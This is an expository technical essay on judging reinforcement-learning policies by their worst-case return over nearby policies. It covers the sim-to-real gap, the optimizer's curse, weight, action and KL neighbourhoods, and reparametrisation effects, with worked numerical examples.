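# Worst-case return over nearby policies as an estimate of how a policy will really perform

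## Why can the policy that scores best in a model disappoint in the world?

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state a decision-maker may face. Engineers and machine-learning researchers usually choose among policies by calculating how well each would do on average in a model of the problem, which may be a physics simulator or a table of estimated probabilities. Every model leaves things out, and the chosen policy often does worse in use than predicted. One proposed remedy is to judge a policy by the lowest score found among policies close to it, instead of by its own score. The problem this remedy would have to fix is easiest to describe in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to search for good policies.

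### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is what the decision-maker does there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, for every state and action. After each action comes a reward, which is a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of the same reward now. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy π is the average over all the runs it could produce:

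J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

A commuter must choose between two buses to a railway station. The state is her location and the time, the action is to board or to wait, and the reward is −1 for every minute between leaving home and reaching her desk (with γ = 1, since the trip soon ends). Her model is the printed timetable. The 8:10 bus reaches the station at 8:28, two minutes before the 8:30 train, and she is at work at 9:00, for a return of −50. The 8:00 bus catches the same train after a longer wait, for a return of −60, so the 8:10 bus scores better in the model. But if the 8:10 bus runs more than two minutes late on 40 per cent of mornings, and she then waits half an hour for the next train, its average return is −50 − 0.4 × 30 = −62. The 8:00 bus still returns −60, because it has twelve minutes to spare.

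The nominal return is the expected return of the exact policy in the modelled problem, here −50 for the later bus. The deployed return is the expected return when the policy is used in the world, here −62. The later bus therefore looks ten minutes better than the earlier one in the model but is two minutes worse in practice.

### Where the gap comes from

Late buses are an example of a dynamics shift, where the real probabilities of moving from state to state differ from the modelled ones. The commuter could also miss her train because she leaves the house three minutes later than planned, which is an implementation error, or because her kitchen clock is slow, which is an observation error. The reward may also be wrong, if she counts minutes when she actually cares about never missing the nine o'clock meeting.

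*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many discrepancies between simulated and real robots by the part of the system where they arise. In the dynamics, most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, simplify the physics of contact, and leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. In actuation, simulated motors respond instantly and in proportion to the command, while real ones lag, and firmware between the policy and the motor filters or caps the policy's commands. In perception, many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance, but the errors of a real depth camera vary with range and surface. The reward can also differ, when the simulated version relies on exact collision data that no sensor on the real robot supplies.

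The same survey separates two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, chiefly in transition probabilities and sensor readings. The performance gap is the difference this makes to one particular policy:

performance gap of π = | nominal return of π − deployed return of π |

The commuter faces a single reality gap, a timetable that omits late running, which produces a performance gap of 12 for one bus and zero for the other. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that the performance gap matters more in practice. They cite work in which a model that was accurate near high-return behaviour gave better control than a uniformly accurate one. Their formal objective is to find the policy with the smallest performance gap, but this is not enough by itself, because a robot that never moves fails equally in simulation and in the laboratory and so has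 a gap of zero. The gap is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the model overestimated or underestimated the return. If a policy was chosen because it scored best in the model, the model probably overestimated its return.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation models on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a replica of that laboratory, built from a 3D scan in the simulator Habitat. With the simulator set up as in a 2019 public competition, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality. Much of the mismatch arose because a robot that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it, and models trained at large scale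 had learned to use this to cut corners through space that no robot can cross. The real robot stopped when it hit a wall. A few changes to the simulator's settings raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and cut the number of reversed pairs to five.

Newer simulators do better on this measure. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, simulated and real success rates correlate at 0.74 over all tasks and at 0.96 on general manipulation alone. But the policy in that comparison was trained on real demonstrations, never in the simulator, so it had not been optimised in a way that could exploit the simulator's faults. The figures are therefore good evidence about the simulator but much weaker evidence about a policy optimised inside it. Even when the correlation is high, the simulator can also rank the best few candidates in the wrong order. For choosing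 between policies, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points to rank-based measures, including one that weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real difference in performance.

### The optimizer's curse

Ordinary noise in the estimates can make a search go wrong, even if the model has no systematic error. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. These decision-makers should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. This effect is also called the winner's curse or postdecision surprise.

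Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true return. Let a be the policy with the highest estimate and b the policy with the highest true return. Then

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(a) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left inequality holds because no policy has a higher true return than b, and the right one because no policy has a higher estimate than a. The last term averages zero because b depends only on the true returns and its estimate is unbiased. The overestimate for the chosen policy therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise can give some other policy a higher estimate than b.

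The size of the effect is clearest when there is nothing to choose. Take 100 policies that all have a true return of zero, and evaluate each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A single estimate stays below 2 with probability 0.977. All hundred stay below 2 with probability 0.977 to the power of 100, which is about 0.10, so nine times in ten the best-looking policy appears to be worth 2 or more. With F and f for the normal distribution function and density, the average of the highest estimate is

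∫ v · 100 · F(v)⁹⁹ · f(v) dv ≈ 2.51

The top-scoring policy thus looks about two and a half standard deviations better than it is. Smith and Winkler's figures are 0.56 for two alternatives, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The gap grows slowly (it is about 3.24 for a thousand policies), but a training run may compare a very large number of parameter settings. It is hard to say how many of those count as separate alternatives, because similar policies share much of their error.

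Error shared by all policies is benign. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good alternatives, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average error is zero. A modelling mistake that adds the same amount to every policy's score does not change the ranking. The harmful mistakes are those that raise some policies' scores relative to others, as the sliding walls did.

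Real differences between the alternatives reduce the expected disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces figures affected by a simulation error. With three alternatives whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision-maker picks the right alternative 73 per cent of the time. When the spacing is two standard deviations, the choice is right 92 per cent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

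A bad forecast can still lead to a harmless choice. If the designer picks the winner among the hundred identical policies, the only harm is a false expectation. But if we add one more policy, with a true return of 1 and an exact estimate, the best of the hundred will almost certainly appear to be worth more than 1, and the designer will reject the only policy worth having. The curse reduces real performance when some scores are less trustworthy than others, because the highest score then tends to be one of the untrustworthy ones.

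Running the simulator for longer is a partial cure. A hundred times as many independent runs per policy cut the standard deviation of the sampling error to a tenth, and the overestimate falls from 2.5 to 0.25. The simulated wall stays slippery however many runs one averages. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the analyst treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and mixes it with a prior expectation. If true returns vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the errors have variance 1, the corrected value is

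m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + 1)

For the hundred identical policies, τ is zero, so the correction removes the whole 2.5. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the probability distributions from somewhere. He instead sets a minimum acceptable outcome q and prefers the policy that can tolerate the largest error before its outcome falls below q. A policy's robustness is (V − q)/s, where s is the scale of its error. This formula requires no prior, but the analyst still needs to know s, and changing q can reverse the ranking of two policies.

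Another common safeguard is to split the data, choosing the policy with a model fitted to one half and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this works when the models' predictions are unbiased and can fail badly when they are not. Two models of the same wrong form share the same errors, so evaluating the policy with the second does not expose the first one's mistakes. Regularisation, which is routinely used to pull a model towards cautious predictions where data are thin, produces the same kind of systematic error.

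To measure the effect, Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment rule could raise employment above what random assignment gives. The usual model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for the real problem run from 22 to 75 per cent. Those gains could still be real, and after Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the original teams produced estimates that do not depend on a model, to establish the gains properly. Model-based evaluation is widespread. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, 53 used it.

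### The same bias in a simulator

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, carry the argument over to robot simulators. A simulator has physical parameters such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays, and nobody knows their true values exactly. Muratore and colleagues treat the parameters as draws from a probability distribution. The score J(θ) of a policy with parameters θ is its expected return averaged over that whole distribution. A training run can use only n sampled simulators, and it maximises the average over those, Ĵₙ(θ). The simulation optimisation bias is

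E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ)

with both maxima taken over all policies. In words, it is the best score on a sample, averaged over samples, minus the best score truly attainable. It is never negative, because on every sample the maximum is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, and that policy's sample score is right on average. If anything the bias understates the disappointment. Its second term is the score of the truly best policy, while the designer holds the policy that won on the sample, which may be worse.

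Computing the second term would take infinitely many simulators, so Muratore and colleagues work with the optimality gap, the amount by which a candidate falls short of the best policy. One can estimate this gap by training a new policy on a sample of simulators and subtracting the candidate's score on that sample from the new policy's. On average, the estimate is too large by exactly the simulation optimisation bias. Since the true gap cannot be negative, the bias cannot exceed the average estimated gap.

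Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses this to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators, then trains several reference policies, each starting from the candidate and using a fresh set. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on the simulators used to train that reference policy, with the same random starting conditions for both. It then resamples the differences to get an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is above a chosen threshold, SPOTA draws more simulators and begins again.

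Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two real machines, a plate that must keep a ball at its centre and a cart that must keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single nominal simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on randomised simulators, whether by SPOTA or by an earlier method, transferred in most cases. These results support randomisation, but they are weaker evidence for the estimated gap as a predictor, since the earlier method did not use one.

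Muratore and colleagues also state that the guarantee holds only if the real system lies within the distribution of simulators. As n grows, the simulation optimisation bias shrinks, which reduces the part of the disappointment caused by sampling too few simulators. But the calculation does not account for a fault that all the simulators share. If every sampled version of Habitat lets robots slide along walls, a policy that slides will score well in each one, and the estimated gap may be close to zero.

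Each of these corrections requires the designer to supply a prior, an error scale or a believable range of simulators in addition to the model. Often the designer has only one simulator and no real trial to check it against. Even then, the designer can compute other numbers for each policy besides its nominal return. One is the neighbourhood worst case, which is the lowest nominal return of any policy within a chosen distance of the one being scored. Which quantity computable in the model predicts deployed return better than the nominal return does?

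## What is the worst-case return over a neighbourhood of policies?

To calculate the neighbourhood worst case, the designer picks a measure of distance between policies, d, and a radius, ρ. The score of a policy π is then

W(π) = min J(π′), over all policies π′ with d(π, π′) ≤ ρ

where J is the nominal return, so every term comes from the same model as before. W never exceeds J(π), because π belongs to its own neighbourhood. At ρ = 0 the two scores are equal, and a wider radius can only lower W or leave it unchanged, since it adds policies to the minimum without removing any.

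Consider a machine with a single dial, which runs once at whatever setting x the designer chooses between 0 and 6. The setting is the whole policy, and the model gives its return as

J(x) = max( 10 − 40|x − 1|, 8 − 2|x − 4| )

This function has a tall, narrow peak at x = 1 and a lower, broad one at x = 4. The nominal return is 10 at x = 1 and 8 at x = 4. If a setting's neighbours are all the settings within 0.1 of it, the worst neighbour of x = 1 returns 10 − 40 × 0.1 = 6.0 and the worst neighbour of x = 4 returns 8 − 2 × 0.1 = 7.8, so W is higher at x = 4. For a small radius ρ, the two scores are 10 − 40ρ and 8 − 2ρ, which are equal at ρ = 2/38, or about 0.053. W ranks the peaks in the same order as the nominal return below that radius and in the opposite order above it.

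The ranking therefore depends on a number that is not part of the model. Ben-Haim's measure of robustness, with the slope of the peak as the error scale, replaces that number with another that must be chosen, the minimum acceptable return. With a minimum of 7, x = 1 tolerates an error of 0.075 and x = 4 an error of 0.5, so x = 4 ranks higher. With a minimum of 7.9, the tolerances are 0.0525 and 0.05, so x = 1 ranks slightly higher.

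Neural-network policies show the same sensitivity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tested 64 randomly perturbed copies of each policy and measured how large the perturbation had to be before half of them failed the task. Policies from evolution strategies, a method that searches by trying random variations, had neighbourhoods 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as those from the standard algorithm PPO, depending on the thresholds.

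### Which policies count as neighbours?

A neural network uses a list of numbers, called weights, to compute its actions, and the most common neighbourhood is a ball around those weights. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train policies against the worst change in weights of length at most ρ. They call a policy flat at a given radius if no change within that radius alters the return. Neither peak in the dial example is flat, because the return starts to fall as soon as the policy moves away from the peak. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relax the definition by letting the return fall by up to a stated amount, which is equivalent to limiting J − W. At a radius of 0.1, the limit would have to be at least 4 for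 the narrow peak to count as flat and at least 0.2 for the broad one.

One can also disturb the actions instead of the weights. At each step the policy chooses an action a, and the machine carries out a + δ, where δ is at most some size β. For the dial this gives the same neighbourhood as before, because the action is the setting and the machine runs only once. In a longer task the two differ, because an error in the weights stays the same for the whole run and so changes the actions in similar states in related ways. Shifts in the actions can vary from step to step, so the worst sequence can push a robot left at one step and right at the next, whichever does more damage.

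Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two neighbourhoods by combining the chosen policy with the worst possible second policy. In one, the second policy takes over completely with probability α at each step, which they compare to a sudden push. The lowest return on the dial is 0, at x = 0, so the score of a setting is

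(1 − α) · J(x) + α · 0

With α = 0.02 this gives 9.8 for x = 1 and 7.84 for x = 4. The ranking is the same for every α below 1, because the formula multiplies every setting's return by the same factor. In a task with many steps the ranking can change, because the harm from one bad action depends on the state the policy has reached. For example, a random push is more likely to make a robot fall off a platform if it walks along the edge than if it keeps to the middle.

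In their other neighbourhood, the second policy contributes a fixed share of every action, so the machine carries out (1 − α)a + αb, where b is the second policy's action. Tessler and colleagues liken this to a constant interfering force. With the same α of 0.02, the worst b moves the dial from 1 to 0.98 + 0.12 = 1.10, for a return of 6.0, and from 4 to 3.92, for a return of 7.84. The narrow peak therefore falls behind under a steady 2 per cent pull, although it stays ahead under takeovers that happen 2 per cent of the time. Tessler and colleagues also prove that some policy without any randomness is always optimal against takeovers, but that the best policy against the steady pull may have to randomise so that the opponent cannot predict which action it is disturbing.

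The last kind of neighbourhood applies to policies that already choose at random. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a nearby policy π′ in a given state is

D(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(a) · log( π′(a) / π(a) )

with the sum taken over actions. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take the worst policy whose divergence from π stays within a limit in every state. They show that it has a simple form. Its probability for each action is proportional to

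π(a) · exp( −Q(a)/λ )

where Q(a) is the expected return after action a, and λ shrinks as the radius grows. In words, the worst neighbour takes the same actions as the original policy but takes the bad ones more often.

The divergence is infinite if π′ ever takes an action that π never takes. A dial fixed at 1 therefore has no neighbours but itself, and its W is 10 at every radius. The radius matters only for a policy with some randomness, such as one that hits its target with probability 0.8 and lands 0.1 too low or 0.1 too high with probability 0.1 each. Its nominal return is 9.2 for a target of 1 and 7.96 for a target of 4. At a KL radius of 0.22, the worst neighbour misses half the time instead of a fifth, and W is 8.0 for the target of 1 and 7.9 for the target of 4. The ranking reverses at a radius of about 0.26. At 1.61 the worst neighbour always misses, so W is 6.0 and 7.8 again, and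 it stays there at larger radii.

| Neighbourhood | Target x = 1 | Target x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal return of the exact setting) | 10 | 8 |
| Settings within 0.1 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Worst action takes over 2% of the time | 9.8 | 7.84 |
| Worst action makes up 2% of every action | 6.0 | 7.84 |
| KL radius 0.22, shaky hand | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Smirnova and colleagues use their score to make a learning system act cautiously while its estimates are poor, not to predict deployed return. They therefore shrink the radius as the system gathers experience.

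"Worst case" can also refer to other quantities. A robust MDP keeps the policy fixed and takes the lowest return over a set of possible dynamics. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) does this with KL balls around the transition probabilities, and warns that results for one shape of set may not carry over to another. The dial example shows that the same caution applies to sets of policies. In *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2023), the worst case is the mean of the lowest 5 per cent of returns over 10,000 runs of one policy. This measures luck within a single policy. Every run of the dial at exactly x = 1 returns 10, so this mean would also be 10, however steep the peak.

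### When is W more reliable than the nominal return?

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, call a worst-case score "a more reliable predictor" of a robot's real performance than its simulated reward. They take the worst case over the states the robot visits rather than over policies, but the phrase is just as ambiguous when applied to W. It could mean that W is a valid lower bound on the deployed return, that W predicts the deployed return with less error than the nominal return does, or that W ranks policies better.

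W is a valid lower bound if the policy the machine carries out lies in the neighbourhood and the model is otherwise correct. The deployed return is then the nominal return of some neighbour, which cannot be lower than W. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) uses the same argument for dynamics, where the minimum over a set of models cannot exceed the true return as long as the set contains the true model. The bound can fail if the policy carried out lies outside the neighbourhood. For example, if the dial slips from 1 to 1.3, the return is 2.6, well below the bound of 6.0 for a radius of 0.1. A larger radius makes the bound more likely to hold but less informative.

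Whether W has the smaller error depends on how much of the modelled damage really happens. Write D for the deployed return, L = J − W for the modelled worst-case loss, and ℓ = J − D for the real loss. The nominal return misses D by |ℓ|, and W misses it by |ℓ − L|. W is nearer when

(ℓ − L)² < ℓ²

which simplifies to L² < 2ℓL, and since L is positive, to

ℓ > L/2

W is therefore the better estimate exactly when the real loss is more than half the modelled worst-case loss. For x = 1 at a radius of 0.1, L is 4, so W is the better estimate only if the deployed return is below 8. If the deployed return is 9, W is a valid bound, but its error is 3 and the nominal return's is only 1. A deployed return of 5 would violate the bound, yet W would be off by only 1, compared with 5 for the nominal return. If the dial is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.1 of its target, the average loss is 2, so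 both estimates miss the average return by 2.

This condition is hard to check in advance, because nobody knows ℓ before deployment. It also has to hold for each policy separately. The same slip might cause most of the modelled loss for one policy and hardly any of it for another.

W can be closer than the nominal return to the real return at every setting and still rank the settings wrongly. Suppose both settings are off by 0.051. The machine then returns 7.96 at x = 1 and about 7.90 at x = 4, so x = 1 is the better choice. The real losses, 2.04 and 0.102, are just over half the modelled losses, 4 and 0.2, so W is the closer estimate at both settings. But W ranks x = 4 first, while the nominal return ranks them correctly.

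A higher W also does not prove that a policy will do better. With slips of up to 0.1, x = 1 may return anything from 6 to 10 and x = 4 anything from 7.8 to 8, so either could do better. If both settings slip by 0.02, x = 1 returns 9.2 and x = 4 returns 7.96. If both slip by 0.08, x = 1 returns 6.8 and x = 4 returns 7.84. The ranges alone can prove that policy a beats policy b only if a's worst neighbour beats b's best neighbour. In that case a's nominal return is also higher than b's, because each nominal return lies within its policy's range. So when W reverses the nominal ranking, the ranges cannot prove that the reversal is correct. The designer needs another reason to accept it, such as evidence that slips are usually large or a strong dislike of bad outcomes.

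Khor and Weng give a theorem that their worst-case score ranks two policies correctly at least as often as the simulated reward does. They argue that moving to the worst-case distribution of states lowers the variance of the reward, that lower variance means a smaller error, and that smaller errors mean a better ranking. The first step can fail. If a robot is upright in 90 per cent of states (reward 1) and fallen in the rest (reward 0), the variance is 0.09. If the worse distribution has it fallen in 30 per cent of states, the variance rises to 0.21. The second step compares only upper limits on the two errors, and the error with the lower limit may still be the larger one. The third step also fails, as the dial example shows.

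Khor and Weng's experiments are more encouraging than their proof. They tested 13 walking policies on a real humanoid robot stepping in place. The rank correlation between simulated and real reward stayed below 0.25, while the correlation between the worst-case score and real reward reached 0.55 at the best radius. They acknowledge that the best radius is hard to find. Because 0.55 is the highest correlation over several radii, it is also open to the optimizer's curse.

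### The same policy with different weights

A ball in weight space has a further problem, because many sets of weights can produce exactly the same policy. Take a tiny network with two weights, whose action in state s is

action = w₁ · w₂ · s

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so they give the same action in every state and the same nominal return. The lowest product within a distance of 0.1 of (1, 1) is about 0.86 (0.9293²), reached by reducing both weights by 0.0707. The point (10, 0) is within the same distance of (10, 0.1), and its product is 0, so the policy stops acting.

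Lee and Yoon relate distances between weights to distances between actions through the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the action changes with each weight. In this network, the Jacobian's length is |s| times the square root of w₁² + w₂², which is about 1.4|s| for the first pair of weights and 10|s| for the second. A ball of the same radius therefore allows changes in action about seven times as large around the second pair as around the first.

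The choice of parameters for a setting can decide which of two settings has the higher W. Suppose the dial setting x is the product w₁ · w₂, and x = 1 is written as (1, 1). At a radius of 0.1, its W is 4.1, because the product can rise to 1.146. If the designer writes x = 4 as (2, 2), its W is 7.4, which is higher than that of x = 1. If the designer instead writes x = 4 as (40, 0.1), its W is 0, because the ball contains a setting of 0, and x = 1 has the higher W.

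Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made this objection to a popular explanation of why neural networks do well on data they have not seen. The explanation is that good networks sit at flat minima, weights around which the training error hardly changes. One measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the highest error within a ball around the weights, just as W is the lowest return within a neighbourhood. Dinh and colleagues studied networks of rectifiers, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying one layer of such a network by a positive number and dividing the next layer by the same number leaves every output unchanged. One can therefore shrink a layer until its length equals the radius of the ball. The ball then contains a network in which that layer is zero, and whose output is the same for every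 input. The pair (10, 0.1) is a small example of this construction. Every minimum of a rectifier network therefore has an equivalent that performs just as well on new data but counts as very sharp.

They also showed that one can flatten or sharpen a minimum at will by changing coordinates. Suppose the designer relabels the dial near 1 so that a change of 0.1 in the reading moves the machine by only 0.005. The machine hasn't changed, but at a radius of 0.1 the W of the narrow peak rises from 6.0 to 9.8. A mild version of this occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020), the regions of high return in weight space were slightly larger when the policy sent its output through a low-level controller.

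*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a 2026 preprint, argues that flatness cannot be what makes networks generalise, because rewriting the weights can raise the curvature of any minimum by a factor of a hundred without changing any prediction. It proposes replacing flatness with weakness, the volume of possible completions compatible with the function the network has learned. Weakness depends on what the network does, so rewriting the weights in this way does not change it. Among 100 networks with the same architecture and training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness.

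The negative sign is what one would expect if flatter networks generalise better, so at face value flatness still had some predictive value in this test, though it was the weaker predictor. The argument about causes is also less convincing when the goal is only to predict, because a measure that a designer could distort by rewriting the weights may still be informative about networks that nobody has rewritten. The preprint adds a rival measure to the work of Dinh and colleagues and compares it with flatness. Its tests used image classifiers and did not measure the returns of policies.

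Some evidence suggests that ordinary training avoids the extreme cases. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled a network's weights partway through training. Sharpness jumped, then quickly fell again as training continued. Comparing W between policies trained by the same method is therefore probably safer than Dinh's construction suggests, but comparing it across methods is riskier. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of a newer training algorithm, notes that networks trained with different optimisers often differ in scale.

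The problem goes away if the designer states the measure of distance and converts it along with the weights. Kristiadi et al. (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, point out that researchers usually leave the measure unstated, and so lose track of it when they rewrite the network. For the two-weight policy, one can measure each change as a fraction of the weight:

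distance² = (change in w₁ / w₁)² + (change in w₂ / w₂)²

At a radius of 0.1, the lowest product is now 0.86 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Adaptive sharpness also scales the disturbance to the weights, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, describes it as the most prominent remedy of this type. Neighbourhoods defined by changes in actions or action probabilities avoid the difficulty, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) act identically. However, a limit on how far an action can shift still depends on the action's units, so a limit of 0.1 is much looser in radians than in degrees.

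Sensitivity to the choice of weights is sometimes correct. If a chip stores each weight with an error of up to 0.1, the version with weights (10, 0.1) is more fragile than the version with weights (1, 1), so the ball should treat them differently. If the errors arise in the motor instead, the two versions will perform equally well, and the designer should measure distance between actions.

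## Why does imperfect implementation justify looking at nearby policies?

W is a lower bound on the deployed return when the model is right and the machine carries out some policy π̃ within the radius ρ of the chosen policy π:

deployed return = J(π̃) ≥ W(π)

To use the bound, the designer doesn't need to know which error will occur or how likely each error is. If the error changes from run to run, the deployed return is an average of the neighbours' returns, and since each of those is at least W, the average is too.

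The bound also avoids the optimizer's curse, because it holds for every policy at once, including the one the search selects. A designer who picks the policy with the highest W will therefore get a return of at least W, provided that W is the true minimum over the neighbourhood.

### What can break the bound

The model must accurately estimate the return of the policy that the machine carries out. If it overestimates that return by up to e, the deployed return can be as low as W − e, where W is the worst-case return over nearby policies. A simulator that lets robots slide along walls overestimates the return of every nearby policy that makes them slide, so it inflates W along with the nominal return.

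Errors larger than ρ also break the bound, though a designer who knows how rare they are can repair it. Suppose each run has its own error, which falls outside the neighbourhood with probability δ, and that no policy returns less than m. Then

deployed return ≥ (1 − δ) · W + δ · m

With W = 60, δ = 0.05 and a worst possible return of m = 0, the guarantee drops from 60 to 57. With m = −1000, it drops to 7. Rare large errors can therefore matter more than the choice of radius.

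The argument also assumes that the machine carries out some fixed policy, which chooses its action from the current state alone. Real errors may depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a machine must drill two holes that line up. Its policy has one weight, w, and drills both holes at position w. The return is 10 minus 100 times the distance between the holes. If w is slightly wrong for the whole run, the holes still line up, so every policy in a ball around w returns 10, and W is 10 at any radius. But if the mounting warms up and shifts the second hole by 0.05, the return falls to 5, even though each hole is within 0.1 of its intended position. No single value of w produces this behaviour, so no policy in the ball represents it.

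A neighbourhood that lets each action shift separately by up to 0.1 does contain it. The worst case there puts the holes 0.2 apart, for a return of −10. Such neighbourhoods cover errors with any dependence on the past, as long as each shift stays within its limit. This is because, with the designer's policy fixed, the shifts can be treated as the moves of an opponent who wants the return to be low. Tessler and colleagues point out that this opponent faces an ordinary MDP. Every MDP of the kind they study has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the opponent cannot lower the return further by remembering the past. The drawback of covering more errors is a much lower W, −10 instead of 10 for the drill.

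A delay makes the machine carry out the action chosen for an earlier state. If the chosen action never changes faster than k units per second, a delay of τ seconds shifts it by at most kτ. For example, a steering command that changes by at most 2 units per second shifts by at most 0.1 units under a delay of 0.05 seconds. A controller that jumps between full left and full right has no such limit, because even a very short delay produces the opposite of the intended action after each jump. The designer can instead include the queue of pending commands in the state, which makes the delay part of the model, so W no longer has to allow for it.

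Errors that grow over time eventually leave any fixed neighbourhood. Suppose each action stays within its limit for T steps and may be anything afterwards, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Compare this machine with one whose errors stay within the limit for ever, which returns at least W. The two earn the same rewards for T steps, and the rewards after that are worth at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) in total. So

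deployed return ≥ W − γᵀ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the last term is about 37 if the drift takes 100 steps to leave the neighbourhood, and about 0.7 if it takes 500. The second figure is small only because of discounting. Friday's output probably matters as much as Monday's to a factory that runs the robot all week, so a slow drift can do a lot of damage there while barely lowering the discounted return.

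### Implementation errors in engineering design

Engineers have used the same argument for designs that involve no sequence of decisions. Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo (2007), in *Robust optimization in electromagnetic scattering problems*, studied systems that engineers can often describe only by numerical simulation. They observe that the usual methods of optimising such systems ignore implementation errors, and that these errors can make an optimised design perform very badly or even violate its constraints. In *Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems* (2010), the same three researchers treat the problem more generally. Write f(x) for the performance of a design x, which is a list of numbers. The robust problem is to choose x so as to maximise

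min f(x + Δ), over all errors Δ of length at most ρ

If x is the list of a policy's weights and f is its nominal return, this minimum is W for a ball in weight space. The formulation assumes that the errors have a known maximum size and can point in any direction, and it assigns them no probabilities. It also uses a single Δ for each design, which suits a part that leaves the factory slightly misshapen and stays that way, but not the mounting that warms up between holes.

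With two objectives, such as speed and fuel use, a design may have several worst neighbours, because the error that slows it most may not be the one that wastes the most fuel. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Biobjective robust simulation-based optimization for unconstrained problems*, therefore compare whole sets of worst cases. Roughly, they reject a design if some rival's worst cases are all better than its own on both objectives. A policy's return avoids this difficulty by combining the objectives into one number, but the designer must then decide in advance how much fuel a second saved is worth.

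### The trembling hand

Game theorists instead introduced small mistakes to test equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Some equilibria rest on threats that no sensible player would carry out. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) proposed a test based on the idea that a player's hand may tremble and select an unintended strategy.

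*Finite games in normal form, part II* (Weibull, 2013) illustrates the test with a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The incumbent can yield or fight. Each cell gives the firm's payoff, then the incumbent's.

| Firm's choice | Incumbent yields | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enter | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Harm itself | −4, 0 | −4, 1 |

With the bottom row set aside for now, it is a Nash equilibrium for the firm to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight. The firm does better to stay out if the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent gets 3 whatever it plans if the firm stays out. But if the firm might enter by mistake, however rarely, the incumbent does better to plan to yield, since against an entrant it gets 2 by yielding and 0 by fighting. The firm then prefers to enter, so the equilibrium that depended on the threat to fight disappears.

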